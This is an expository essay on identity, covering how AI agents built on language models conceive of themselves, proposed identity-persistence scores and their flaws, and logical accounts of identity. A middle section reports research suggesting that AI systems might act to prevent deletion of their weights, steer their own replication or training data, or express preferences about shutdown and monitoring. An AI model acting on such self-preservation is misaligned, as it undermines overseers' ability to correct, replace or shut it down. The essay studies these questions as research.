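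De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large models. The corridor is an easy case, because the new model differs by only one cell. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems. Some concern the level of detail, and range from cases where one model reduces simply to another to cases where the models have no common measure. Others concern the physical or social context.

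Kosoy and Appel object that a translation like φ is another bridge rule and has the same faults. In their theory, an agent values computations whatever physical model it uses, so its goal is still about the same things when the physics changes. But to value diamonds, the agent must first choose a theory of physics in which to define "diamond". It then values the simulations that this theory describes. Definitions from chemistry and from quantum mechanics may agree in our universe but disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel consider the choice between them a matter of definition.

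Self-descriptions can fail in the same way as goals. Suppose the learning program's first model contains a single object, "the controller", and its goal is to keep this object running. A better model distinguishes the board, the run and the saved file, and allows one run on B and another on C. The program then has to decide which of these "the controller" referred to. De Blanc's method can't settle this, because it connects the two models through the agent's possible inputs and outputs and requires those to stay fixed. After the copying, B and C each have their own inputs and outputs.

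## Measuring identity in agents built on language models

Suppose the engineer now builds a heating controller around a *language model*, a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The *scaffold*, the software around the model, gives the model a description of the job and the thermometer readings as text, and carries out the model's commands. The scaffold also keeps a memory file and copies useful entries into the model's input.

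An experimenter can reset an agent built on a language model, copy it or edit its memory, and ask it each time who it is. Researchers have used these methods to measure identity, but they first had to decide what to measure.

### Six things the agent could be

*The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on how AI systems conceive of themselves, considers several boundaries that a model could adopt. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists six of them: weights, instance, persona, scaffolded system, lineage and collective. They lead to different accounts of what happens when the engineer copies the memory file or the supplier replaces the model with a newer version.

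| Candidate | What it is | She copies the memory file and runs both copies | The company replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training fixed in the model | Still one agent | A different agent |
| Instance | One conversation | One agent per conversation | The next conversation was going to be a new agent anyway |
| Persona | The character that appears in the replies | One character in two places | The same agent, if the new model keeps up the character |
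| Scaffolded system | The model with its prompts, memory and tools | Two agents from then on | Arguably the same agent with a new part |
| Lineage | A series of model versions | Still one agent | The same agent |
| Collective | Many instances taken together | One agent with more members | Depends on who counts as a member |

According to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, writers on what a model's "I" refers to, including David Chalmers and Murray Shanahan, have mostly approached the question through role play. A model computes many characters, including the familiar helpful assistant, so the persona is a natural candidate for what "I" refers to, much as "I" in a novel refers to the narrator and not the printing press. But the engineer's assistant also switches on a real heater, which a character can do only through a scaffold.

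The choice affects what counts as self-preservation. *The Artificial Self* points out that an AI that takes itself to be its weights might try to prevent their deletion, while one that takes itself to be a persona might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. Developers have partly made the choice already. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* observes that Anthropic treats preserving a retired model's weights as a matter of the model's welfare. It also observes that developers' rules forbid models from pursuing their own enhancement but don't define the self that would be enhanced.

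### Asking models what they would rather be

*The Artificial Self* also reports experiments that assigned a boundary to a model through its *system prompt*, the text that a scaffold places before a conversation, and measured its behaviour on a task where it could misbehave. The paper concludes that changing the boundary can change behaviour as much as changing the goal. It also shows that a persona produced by extra training could direct its own replication into fresh weights, which is some evidence that a persona and a set of weights are different things.

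The behavioural result shows that models act on the descriptions they receive, but not that any description is correct, since an actor's behaviour also changes with the role.

In another of the experiments, each model received one identity in its system prompt, read a list of seven under neutral labels, and rated on a five-point scale how much it would like to be switched to each. *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, a follow-up by a different author, describes this design. One of the seven identities was a version of the "weights" identity with added contradictions, and models consistently rated it lowest. *The Artificial Self* suggests that a coherent identity is easier for a text predictor to model.

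The follow-up was designed to address a suspicion that the contradictory identity did badly partly because it was the only contradictory one and appeared beside its coherent counterpart. It therefore used coherent and contradictory versions of six identities, in twelve mixtures, and never showed both versions of one identity together. It covered five models (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3) in 4,200 trials, which produced 29,400 ratings.

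Every coherent identity had a higher average rating than its contradictory version, but models tended to favor a contradictory identity when it was in their own system prompt. They gave it the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of this tendency, because they preferred whatever identity they had been given in every set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes explained them away, for instance by deciding that someone had planted the contradictory sentences and that it could ignore them. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences between models may be noise.

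These ratings can't settle which candidate is the agent. If a model endorses an identity because that identity is in its prompt, the endorsement is not independent evidence. Training can have a similar effect. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* describes an experiment in which models trained to claim consciousness also expressed related preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring.

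### Whether memory gives the agent a stable identity

In their position paper, Perrier and Bennett trace their doubts about the identity of language model agents to four features of the underlying models:

- **Statelessness:** the model keeps no record of one exchange when it processes the next, unless the scaffold puts that record into its input.
- **Stochasticity:** the model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.
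- **Semantic sensitivity:** a small change of wording in the input can change the output a great deal.
- **Linguistic intermediation:** everything reaches the model as text, including the description of the agent and the description of its surroundings, which makes the two hard to separate.

Perrier and Bennett argue that a memory file hides the problems without fixing them, because it only adds text to the input and never updates the model itself. Their argument is more convincing for some of the four features than for others.

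The reply about statelessness is correct if the agent is the weights, but not if it is the scaffolded system. While Machine A's processor was working on the lights, it also kept nothing of the heating program except what it had saved in memory, and nobody would conclude that the heating run had no state. However, an operating system restores everything a paused program needs, while a scaffold usually picks out a few entries that look relevant and may miss the one that matters. Persistent memory therefore gives the system a lasting state, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will have the right part of it when it acts.

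Randomness also remains when an agent has memory, but it threatens identity less than Perrier and Bennett suggest. Someone who chooses her lunch by tossing a coin is the same person whichever way it lands. But random answers make it harder to infer an agent's lasting traits from a few replies.

Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, and memory can make it worse. Memories lengthen the input, and as it gets longer, the instructions that define the agent may have less influence on the output. Linguistic intermediation also remains as long as the scaffold passes memories to the model as text, but this mainly makes it hard for the *model* to tell the agent from its surroundings. The engineer can see from the scaffold's code which memory file and which heater belong to the agent.

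Memory also makes agents hard to count. Two agents can use the same model and partly overlapping memory files, and Perrier and Bennett consider it unclear whether these are separate agents or two views of one system. One agent can also switch between memory files. These problems arise only because the agent has a memory outside the model.

### Five scores

Perrier and Bennett accept that how far these features damage an agent's identity is largely an empirical question. To measure it, Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, start by defining an agent's identity over a period as those of its attributes that stay nearly constant:

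> attribute a belongs to the identity if d(a at t, a at t′) ≤ ε for all times t and t′ in the period

Here d measures distance and ε is a tolerance. An attribute might be the agent's name, role or goal. The paper then proposes five scores, each from 0 to 1.

| Score | What the tester does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Starts the agent N times and asks who it is | Share of answers within δ of a reference description, using the reference that gives the largest share |
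| Continuity | Asks about things the agent learned earlier in the session | Correct answers ÷ questions asked |
| Consistency | Asks each question in several wordings | Share of pairs of answers within a set distance of each other, averaged over the questions |
| Persistence | Asks for a self-description F in each of D sessions | Average over successive sessions of max(0, 1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) ÷ (largest distance between any two sessions + ε)) |
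| Recovery | Misleads the agent, then corrects it | max(0, 1 − d(corrected, reference) ÷ (d(misled, reference) + ε)) |

In the last two formulas, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a misleading instruction moves the agent's self-description 0.4 away from the reference, and a correction reduces that distance to 0.1. The agent has recovered three quarters of the distance, so its recovery score is about 0.75.

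Perrier and Bennett tested agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The same model wrote the agents' profiles, such as an "EcoUrban Architect" with a role, a version number and a catchphrase, and it also helped to evaluate the answers. To measure distances between texts, the experimenters converted each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They ran five experiments, one for each score, but calculated all five scores every time:

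| What the experiment focused on | Identifiability | Continuity | Consistency | Persistence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remembering within a session | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answering reworded questions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping its identity across sessions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovering from a misleading instruction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

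Perrier and Bennett interpret the zeros for self-identification as the agents' failure to state their name and role reliably, though they add that a less strict matching rule might help. The formula compares whole texts, so an agent that gave the right name in one short sentence could still fail to match a longer reference description. The zero for consistency may be misleading for a similar reason. It came from factual questions such as what the capital of France is, and two correct answers can be worded differently. Even a perfect score on such questions would be weak evidence of identity, because two different agents should both answer "Paris".

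Every entry in the table is exactly 0 or 1, which is surprising because the experimenters typically ran each condition 30 to 50 times on a model with random outputs. The table also gives no measure of spread. The experimenters contradict themselves on recovery. They report that strong corrections restored the recovery score in the last experiment, but their table gives the score as 0, and elsewhere they describe it as indicating failure. The figures are best treated as a trial of the method and as weak evidence about newer models.

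The experimenters also tracked how far each attribute drifted from the original profile. By the sixth turn of the first experiment, the agent's role and version number had drifted far, while its main directive and catchphrase stayed fairly stable. Identity in this sense can therefore change in some respects and not others, unlike numerical identity.

After the identity tests, each agent had to choose tools for the stages of a plan while another model inserted irrelevant text into its instructions. Agents that scored zero for identifiability could still plan well if they had suitable tools. In the experiment on separate sessions, agents with and without retrieved memories both scored perfectly for persistence, but those with retrieved memories chose and described their tools less well. Perrier and Bennett call this counter-intuitive and conclude that the way a memory enters the next task may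 matter more than whether the agent can recall it. They also outline an experiment that would disrupt agents' identity halfway through a task and restore it for only some of them. This would better test whether a stable identity improves performance, but they don't report any results.

### Problems with tolerance and drift

Two of the definitions have faults that better data wouldn't remove. Perrier and Bennett assume that two states of an agent count as equivalent if and only if each attribute differs by no more than its tolerance, and that this is an equivalence relation, which must be transitive. In general it isn't. Take a single attribute with a tolerance of 0.1, and three states in which its value is 0, 0.06 and 0.12:

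- 0 and 0.06 differ by 0.06, so they match.
- 0.06 and 0.12 differ by 0.06, so they match.
- 0 and 0.12 differ by 0.12, so they don't match.

So matching isn't transitive and, like other kinds of resemblance, can't be identity.

We could repair this by counting states as the same if a chain of matching states connects them. This makes the relation transitive, but an agent could then turn into anything and still count as the same agent, as long as it changed slowly. We could also divide the scale into fixed bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and count two states as the same if they fall in the same band. This is also transitive, but it separates 0.09 from 0.11 while treating 0.01 and 0.09 as the same.

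The original definition of identity avoids this problem because it requires an attribute to change by no more than the tolerance between *any* two times in the period. The attribute in the example belongs to the agent's identity over the first two states and over the last two, but not over all three. Perrier and Bennett accept that what counts as the agent depends on the period considered. Someone who asks whether one agent lasted all winter can then learn only that certain of its attributes did.

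The persistence score has a different fault. It divides each change by the largest distance observed between any two sessions. With only two sessions, there is only one distance, so the formula divides it by itself. If that distance is D₁₂, the score is

> 1 − D₁₂ ÷ (D₁₂ + ε) = ε ÷ (D₁₂ + ε)

With ε set to 0.0001, a tiny drift of 0.01 scores about 0.01 and a large drift of 0.5 scores about 0.0002. Both are close to zero, while identical descriptions score 1, so the score can detect a change but barely measures its size.

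The problem remains with more sessions. Suppose an agent's self-description moves in one direction by 0.05 from each session to the next, so that by the eleventh session it is 0.5 from where it began. Each change is a tenth of the largest distance between any two of its descriptions, so the agent scores about 0.9. A second agent alternates between two almost identical descriptions, 0.01 apart. Each of its changes equals its largest distance, so it scores close to 0. Dividing instead by a fixed distance chosen in advance, such as the typical distance between unrelated agents, would give the second agent the higher score.

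It is therefore puzzling that the experiment on separate sessions, which had only two sessions, gave a persistence score of 1 both with and without retrieved memories. Under the formula, that score requires either identical embeddings or an unusually large ε. Yet the agents without retrieved memories restarted from their basic profile and lost the strategic goal they had received in the first session. Either the self-descriptions left that goal out, or the calculation differed from the published formula.

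### Present in turn but never together

All five scores depend on the agent's answers to questions. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) argues that an agent can answer every question about itself correctly and still act as if part of its identity were missing.

Suppose the engineer's assistant has the name Ember, the role of keeping the room warm, and the constraint that it must never heat an empty room. Each is an *ingredient* of its identity. An ingredient is *active* at a given step if it is present in a form that can affect what the model does next, for example as a sentence in its input. Now consider a window of three steps:

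| Step | Name | Role | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Active | – | – |
| 1 | – | Active | – |
| 2 | – | – | Active |

Each ingredient is active somewhere in the window, which Perrier and Bennett call *occurrence*. But the three are never all active at the same step, so there is no *co-instantiation*. If the room is cold and empty at step 1, the assistant may well switch the heater on, and at step 2 it can correctly state the rule it has just broken.

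The table proves that occurrence doesn't imply co-instantiation. The reverse implication does hold, because if all three ingredients are active at one step, each of them is active somewhere in the window. In general, for any conditions p and q,

> (at some step, p and q) implies (at some step, p) and (at some step, q)

but the converse fails. Perrier and Bennett note that this is a standard fact of modal logic, the logic of what is possible or sometimes the case.

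They turn the distinction into two scores. *Weak persistence* is the share of windows in which every ingredient occurs, and *strong persistence* is the share in which all the ingredients are active at one step. Here is a trace of six steps:

| Step | Name | Role | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Active | Active | Active |
| 1 | Active | – | – |
| 2 | – | Active | – |
| 3 | – | – | Active |
| 4 | Active | – | – |
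| 5 | Active | – | – |

With windows of three steps, one starting at each of steps 0 to 3, the results are:

| Window | Does every ingredient occur? | Are all active at one step? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–2 | Yes | Yes, at step 0 |
| Steps 1–3 | Yes | No |
| Steps 2–4 | Yes | No |
| Steps 3–5 | No, the role is missing | No |

Weak persistence is 3/4 and strong persistence is 1/4. Strong persistence can never be higher than weak persistence, but it can be 0 when weak persistence is 1. This happens in every window of two or more steps if one ingredient is active only on even steps and another only on odd steps.

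Even the strong score is too weak for safety. Perrier and Bennett say that constraints must be active together with goals when the agent selects an action, but their score only requires this at at least one step in the window. The window of steps 0–2 passes because of step 0, although the constraint is inactive at step 2, when the assistant might act. A stricter test would check only the steps where the agent makes a decision. If the assistant in the trace made a decision at every step, it would pass at one of the six steps.

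The scores also depend on what counts as active. Under the formal definition, an ingredient that depends on the memory store is active whenever the right entry exists there. But an example in the same paper treats a stored entry as inactive until the scaffold retrieves it. If Ember's name, role and constraint stayed in its memory file throughout, both scores would be 1 under the definition, but still 3/4 and 1/4 under the example's reading. That reading fits the argument better, because an entry that never reaches the model can't affect its choice.

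### What different scaffolds allow

The original heating program did not have this problem, because it read the target and the latest reading together each time it decided whether to switch the heater on. Perrier and Bennett make the same point about older designs for artificial agents, in which the agent consults its stored beliefs and goals together. They also derive several results about scaffolds for agents built on language models.

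If a scaffold can never make all the ingredients active at once, strong persistence is zero. For example, an agent's identity might exist only as text in its input, with room for 1,000 words of it. If the identity has four ingredients of at least 300 words each, at most three can be active together, so the agent would fail at every step.

Retrieving documents from memory can raise weak persistence, provided the scaffold searches for the missing ingredient and doesn't push out any others. But it can lower strong persistence, for example when an agent starts with a short block of text containing its whole identity and loses part of it as long retrieved passages fill its input. This could explain why retrieved memories made planning worse in the earlier experiment, but Perrier and Bennett did not record which ingredients were active there.

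Correcting an agent by talking to it also has limits. If five ingredients have drifted and a prompt can change only two of them, recovery can't exceed 2/5, even if the agent apologizes convincingly. In one example, an agent assures a user that it never stores personal data while its memory module is writing the whole conversation to disk. Better wording wouldn't stop the module, so the scaffold would have to change.

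These results are mathematical, and Perrier and Bennett leave it to future work to measure how often real agents have the problem. Many scaffolds could avoid the simplest version by repeating a short statement of name, role and constraint in every input. The ingredients would then be present together, but parts of a long input sometimes have no effect on a model's output. The engineer would still need to check that the constraint affected what the assistant did. She could remove the constraint at a decision step and see whether the assistant's choice changed.

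### Scoring a copy

Suppose that Ember passes every test. The engineer then copies its memory file and system prompt to another machine, and leaves both assistants running on the same model. The original's last self-description before the copying and each assistant's first one afterwards may all be identical, which would make the persistence score from the original to either assistant 1. But they can't both be the original, for the same reasons as in any case of fission.

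A stranger's assistant with the same prompt could match the reference description too, so the scores measure qualitative sameness. Also requiring continuity would exclude the stranger's assistant but not the engineer's copy.

The scores are still useful. Once the engineer has specified a system, its important attributes, a tolerance and a period, it is a matter of fact whether the system keeps those attributes, and she has good reason to care whether Ember's constraint is active when the room is empty. But she can't use the scores to decide which system to specify. Perrier and Bennett define an agent's trajectory as a sequence of scaffold states, one for each step, and calculate their scores from it. After the copying, one trajectory runs from the original machine through the first assistant, and another from the original machine through the second. Both can score perfectly, so the engineer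 needs a criterion of identity to decide whether either is the history of a single agent.

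## Explaining identity by shared properties, or doing without it

A criterion for when two stretches of execution belong to one agent takes the stretches for granted. It assumes that they exist and that we can already tell one from another. A more ambitious project would explain identity itself without first assuming that certain objects exist, or, in Quine's terms, without ontological commitment. That phrase can mean three different things:

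- without assuming *material* objects, so that the explanation may mention properties or numbers but not machines or stones
- without assuming *additional* objects, so that it may mention whatever we already accept, such as the machines in a server room, but nothing new
- without assuming *any* objects.

A theory that replaced every machine with a set of numbers would avoid material objects, but it would need sets, which the engineer may never have accepted.

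### Sharing every property

Leibniz's law and its converse, the *identity of indiscernibles*, together look like a definition:

> a = b if and only if, for every property F, a has F if and only if b has F

Logicians call this formula *second-order* because its variable F takes the place of a predicate rather than a name. By Quine's test, anyone who accepts the formula must accept properties as the values of F, so someone who believed only in machines would have to accept additional objects. Some philosophers read such variables differently, and MacBride argues that quantifying over relations in this way is unintelligible. On any reading, the formula is about a and b, so it still requires objects.

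What counts as a property also matters. If "being *a*" is one, the definition is true but circular, since anything that shares this property with *a* is *a*. Décio Krause, in *Quantum mechanics, ontology, and non-reflexive logics* (2018), shows that standard set theory makes the identity of indiscernibles hold automatically. For any object *a*, there is a set whose only member is *a*, so belonging to that set is a property that only *a* has.

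Defining identity by shared properties explains it only if all the properties are *qualitative*, meaning that they don't concern any particular thing. Weighing two kilograms is an example. *Chasing Individuation* (2016) describes the alternative as an appeal to a *haecceity*, a thing's basic property of being that very thing. This guarantees that distinct things differ, but it assumes what we wanted to explain.

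### Two spheres and two machines

In 1952 the philosopher Max Black imagined a universe containing only two exactly similar iron spheres. *Can We Do Without Fundamental Individuals?* (Dasgupta, 2017) discusses a version in which the spheres are two miles apart. They have the same shape, colour and mass, and each is two miles from an iron sphere. They share every qualitative property, so the definition implies that there is only one sphere.

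The same can happen with computers. Suppose a room would look exactly the same if rotated by half a turn, and nothing exists outside it. Two identical machines stand one metre apart, on opposite sides of the room's centre, and run the controller with identical logs and readings. Nobody is there to call one "the left-hand machine", and adding an observer to do so would break the symmetry. Under the definition, there is again only one machine, although we described two.

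A defender can deny that such a world is possible, or redescribe it as containing one sphere that is two miles from itself. The redescription would make sense if space curved back on itself, so that travelling two miles in a straight line from the sphere led back to it. But that seems to be a different world from Black's, and Dasgupta finds replies of this kind unsatisfying.

In a real building, dust or a scratch would distinguish the machines, so the definition may never mislead an engineer. But the example shows that if the definition gives the right count, it does so because our world happens to be varied enough.

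### A definition from a short list of predicates

Someone who doesn't want to accept properties can use a language with a fixed list of predicates. Suppose it has only two: C, "runs the controller", and M, "is one metre from". Then we can define identity without a variable for properties:

> x = y if and only if
> (Cx if and only if Cy), and
> for every z, (Mxz if and only if Myz) and (Mzx if and only if Mzy)

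This is the Hilbert–Bernays account, which Quine also presented. *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* (2011) points out that the mathematicians David Hilbert and Paul Bernays did not endorse it. The variables x, y and z range over objects we already accept, so the account needs no additional ones. It does need those objects, which in our example are material.

The account gives the right answer for the symmetrical room. The two machines, m and n, both run the controller, so C doesn't distinguish them. But if z is n, then Mmz is true, because m is one metre from n, while Mnz is false, because n isn't one metre from itself. So there are two machines under this definition. The predicate "is two miles from" distinguishes Black's spheres in the same way.

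If we remove M from the language, the definition reduces to "Cx if and only if Cy" and counts m and n as one. Under this definition, adding a word to the engineer's vocabulary could increase the number of machines. *Logical aspects of quantum (non-)individuality* (2008) therefore treats identity in this sense as sameness relative to chosen properties and relations.

### Relations that nothing has to itself

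Simon Saunders used the Hilbert–Bernays account to defend a weaker form of the identity of indiscernibles, which he applied to quantum particles. This form allows two things to share all their qualitative properties if they are *weakly discernible*, meaning that they stand in a relation that nothing has to itself, such as being a metre apart.

The definition by shared properties could not use this difference. Machine m is one metre from n, and n is not one metre from itself, but being one metre from n isn't a qualitative property, because it concerns a particular machine. The Hilbert–Bernays account needs no such property, because z can take n as its value.

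Critics object that this is circular. The test yields a difference only because n is already there for m to be a metre from. If the room had held one machine, no value of z would have produced that difference. It seems more natural to explain the distance by the fact that there are two machines than the other way round.

Saunders's defenders can answer that a definition only has to give the right count without using the identity sign, and that his does. They could also hold that relations are more basic than the things they relate. But the argument still assumes that nothing is a metre from itself, which could be false in a small enough curved space. Weak discernibility is therefore better as a test of how many things there are than as an explanation of why there are that many.

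### Leaving out the identity sign

In his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed doing without a sign for identity. His convention uses one sign for each object and different signs for different objects. In ordinary logic, x and y can both stand for machine A, so "there is an x and there is a y such that x runs the controller and y runs the controller" is true even if only A runs it. On Wittgenstein's convention, the sentence is true only if at least two things run the controller.

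Write ∃x for "there is an x such that", ∀z for "for every z", and C for "is a machine that runs the controller". "Exactly two machines run the controller" then has these translations:

> Ordinary logic: ∃x ∃y (Cx and Cy and x ≠ y and ∀z (if Cz, then z = x or z = y))
>
> Wittgenstein's convention: ∃x ∃y (Cx and Cy), and not ∃x ∃y ∃z (Cx and Cy and Cz)

The translation without the identity sign means "at least two, and not at least three". Other sentences get longer under Wittgenstein's convention. "Some machine restarts some machine" ordinarily allows for a machine that restarts itself, so we have to add that case separately.

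The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka showed in 1956 that logic can work this way, and he distinguished a stricter form of the convention. Consider a shorter translation:

> ∃x ∃y (Cx and Cy and not ∃z Cz)

On the strict form, z must differ from x and y because it lies within the reach of their quantifiers, so the sentence correctly means "exactly two". On the weaker form, a variable must differ only from other variables that occur within its own quantifier's reach. Only z occurs in "Cz", so z can again be one of the two machines, and the sentence contradicts itself. *On Ramsey's 'Silly Delusion' Regarding Tractatus 5.53* (2009) reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey at first mistook the strict form for Wittgenstein's own. It also proves that the strict form and ordinary logic with identity can each interpret the other.

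Wehmeier (2004), in *Wittgensteinian Predicate Logic*, gave the idea a convenient proof system and showed that it proves all and only the valid sentences. Unusually, the values a variable can take under this convention depend on which other variables occur with it. *Wittgensteinian Predicate Logic and Compositionality* (2024) examines whether the meaning of a sentence is still determined by the meanings of its parts. The answer depends on a technical choice that makes no difference in ordinary logic.

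Names cause more trouble. If the engineer's notes and the operating system have different labels for one process, she can't use both as names under the convention, so she can't even ask whether they label the same process. *Wittgensteinian tableaux, identity, and co-denotation* adds a predicate for "these names stand for the same thing", but it works only between names, so she can't replace the names with variables. Mitsch (2025), in *Why Should Identity Be Logical*, separates three jobs that identity does in reasoning: coordinating variables, replacing an expression by its definition, and recording that names refer to the same thing. Wittgenstein's convention takes over the first.

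This approach requires no additional objects, not even properties. It also describes the symmetrical room correctly without any way of telling the machines apart. But its variables still range over machines, and to explain the convention we have to say that different variables take *different* values. The approach therefore still relies on the distinction that the identity sign expressed, even though it removes the sign.

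### Sentences without variables

Quine uses bound variables to test what speakers are committed to, so a language without them might seem to commit its speakers to nothing. In *Ontological Nihilism*, Turner (2009) examines whether such a language could describe a world with no objects. "It is raining" reports rain without mentioning a thing that rains. The philosopher Peter Strawson noticed that we could similarly say "it is catting" instead of "there is a cat".

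This works only for simple sentences. "It is warming and controlling" could mean that something is warm and runs the controller, or that something is warm and something, possibly something else, runs the controller. To express the first meaning, we have to combine the two predicates before making a sentence from them.

Quine's *Variables Explained Away* (1960) does this with *predicate functors*, expressions that turn predicates into other expressions. In Turner's version they are:

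| Functor | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ∼ | Negates a predicate | "monitors" becomes "does not monitor" |
| & | Joins two predicates | "is warm" and "runs the controller" become "is warm and runs the controller" |
| Inv (two forms) | Reorders a predicate's places | "monitors" becomes "is monitored by" |
| Pad | Adds an idle place at the front | "runs the controller" becomes a predicate of a pair, true if the second member runs it |
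| ∆ | Closes one place | "monitors" becomes "monitors something" |

Let C mean "runs the controller" and I mean "is identical to". We can say that at least two things run the controller as follows:

1. C & Pad(C) is true of a pair if both members run the controller.
2. C & Pad(C) & ∼I is true of a pair if both run it and they are distinct.
3. ∆∆(C & Pad(C) & ∼I) closes both places and leaves a complete sentence.

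With these functors and the predicate I, we can translate every sentence of ordinary first-order logic without names. But this predicate is basic in the new language, so removing the variables does not explain identity.

### A world of properties

*Individuals* (Dasgupta 2009) uses a language of this kind to argue that the material world fundamentally contains no individuals. It compares individuals to absolute velocity, the velocity a thing would have independently of everything else. In Newton's physics, adding the same velocity to everything never changes how things move relative to one another, so no instrument could detect the difference. Most physicists conclude that absolute velocity isn't real.

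Dasgupta applies the same reasoning to a slingshot that launches an object called Peter. If it had launched Paul, an object with the same mass, shape and charge, the path would have been the same. Likewise, if a perfect duplicate had stood in machine A's place from the beginning, every reading and signal would have been the same. Which individual is present therefore makes no difference to what happens and cannot be detected. Dasgupta allows that, if there were individuals, we could still follow one over time. But following machine A would not tell us whether we lived in the world with A or the one with its duplicate.

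The argument counts more strongly against facts about *which* machine is present than against machines themselves. Someone could accept machines but deny that swapping two perfect duplicates creates a new possibility. Dasgupta replies that this denial adds a separate claim about what is possible, while his own view implies that the swap makes no difference. *Identifying Primitive Individuals* (Wörner 2024) defends basic individuals against Dasgupta's argument.

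An older way to eliminate basic individuals is the *bundle theory*, which says a thing is a bundle of properties that occur together. It fails for Black's two spheres, because they share all their properties and so would be one bundle. Dasgupta instead describes the whole situation at once. His counterpart of ∆ turns the relation of loving into the property of being loved by someone, and then into a state of affairs in which love occurs. The fundamental facts are about which of these states obtain. For Black's world, the relevant state includes distance and non-identity, so the account allows two spheres.

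This view avoids material objects at the fundamental level, but it still treats properties as things. Someone who had accepted only machines would have to accept properties as additional objects.

The view also requires explanations to be oddly global. "Something is warm" and "something runs the controller" don't settle whether one thing does both, so we can't build up the world from such facts separately. Nor can we explain why this very machine exists by describing the room, because a duplicate could stand in a room just like it. A description of the entire cosmos might be enough, but it would include distant stars that seem irrelevant to the machine. Dasgupta concludes that qualitative facts explain all the facts about individuals together, although no single fact about an individual has its own explanation.

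### Whether the new language says "there is" after all

Someone who wants no objects at all must give up properties too, and Turner argues that the functor language can't help them do this. He imagines Eustace, who denies that anything is blue but applies the word "eulb" to exactly what everyone else calls blue. We would conclude that "eulb" means blue. In general, if two languages differ in only one word, and speakers are disposed to use the two words in the same circumstances, those words mean the same.

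Most of the functors only do what variables do, and variables alone don't commit anyone to the existence of anything. For example, "is an x such that x is warm" just means "is warm". The exception is ∆, which people who deny that there are objects use exactly where others use "there is something". Turner infers that the two mean the same thing.

They can reply that this begs the question, because two sentences can be acceptable in the same circumstances and still describe those circumstances differently. The reply is fair, but they would then have to explain ∆ without using the word "something", and everyone learns ∆ through that word.

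They could instead let ∆ close all of a predicate's places together, so that ∆(monitors) means only "monitoring is going on". But expressing "something monitors nothing" requires closing one place, negating the result, and then closing the other. They would therefore need endless new basic expressions, one for each such pattern, and could not explain why some of these sentences imply others. Turner (2018), in *On Doing Without Ontology*, is less confident about part of this dilemma and considers a version of the view that might escape it.

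The objection has less force against Dasgupta, because his functors form names of properties and states, and he then says that some states obtain. But he can say this only because he accepts properties as objects. Russell (2017), in *Quality and Quantifiers*, likewise separates the view that there are no objects from the view that reality is ultimately qualitative. He argues that those who hold the qualitative view should also deny that quantified sentences show how the world really is.

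### Whether identity is basic

The philosopher Otávio Bueno would not be surprised that these proposals keep needing identity. In *Why Identity is Fundamental* (2014) he gives four reasons to consider it basic:

- Every conceptual system presupposes it.
- Nothing can be an individual without definite conditions for being the same.
- Nobody can define it, even in systems that seem to have the resources.
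- Quantifying over objects makes sense only if those objects have identity.

Krause and Arenhart (2015), in *Is identity really so fundamental?*, examine each reason and find none compelling. According to *The Dilemma of Quantum Individuality Beyond Particle Metaphysics* (2020), they hold that we need at most a relation of discernibility. To apply the word "warm", for instance, we have to tell warm rooms from cold ones, but we don't have to know whether this is the room we were in yesterday.

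Bueno's claim about definition holds up well against the Hilbert–Bernays account, because we can't know whether a vocabulary is rich enough without already knowing which things are distinct. But some theories may still be able to do without a notion that nobody can define. The claims about individuals and quantification depend partly on whether there can be a definite number of things that have no identity, as some philosophers believe is true of quantum particles.

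We can often count controllers at one moment by differences in their properties, such as the different logs on B and C. But such differences aren't enough to follow one controller over time, because its log may grow while it remains the same controller.

### Explaining identity facts

Even if identity is indispensable, particular facts about it may have explanations. *The Metaphysics of Identity* (Shumener 2017) surveys views on whether such facts are fundamental, using the examples that the Eiffel Tower is identical to the Eiffel Tower and that it is distinct from the Louvre. The explanations sought are of what makes such a fact hold, not of what caused it. In Dasgupta's example, an event is a cricket match because people are hitting and throwing a ball according to certain rules, while the teams' earlier arrangements are what caused the match.

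Qualities might explain why the Eiffel Tower is distinct from the Louvre, but they don't easily explain why Black's spheres are distinct from each other. Another answer is that things are identical or distinct simply because they exist. Shumener and the philosopher Alexis Burgess challenge this by asking why the existence of some individuals should make them identical in one case and distinct in another. Rubenstein defends it in *Grounding Identity in Existence*. Whether or not he succeeds, this explanation starts from the existence of the objects, so it can't be free of ontological commitment.

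Litland (2024) raises a difficulty for explanations of identity that vary with the kind of thing. Every true identity statement relates a thing to itself, so if a is b, the fact that a = b is just the fact that a = a. Stones, numbers and controllers are all identical to themselves, and it is unclear why their kind should matter. One proposal that treats all kinds alike is that such facts are *zero-grounded*, meaning that they have an explanation that requires no further facts.

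Suppose the controller on B is the one that ran on A. Whatever explains why it is identical to itself also explains why a stone is identical to itself, so the explanation can't mention saved files or copying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis concluded that identity raises no philosophical problems and that debates which seem to be about it are about something else. Lowe also took the concept of identity to be primitive but, as quoted in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), held that different kinds of things have different *criteria* of identity. On either view, the engineer can leave self-identity unexplained and ask what makes a stretch of execution on A and one on B belong to a single controller.

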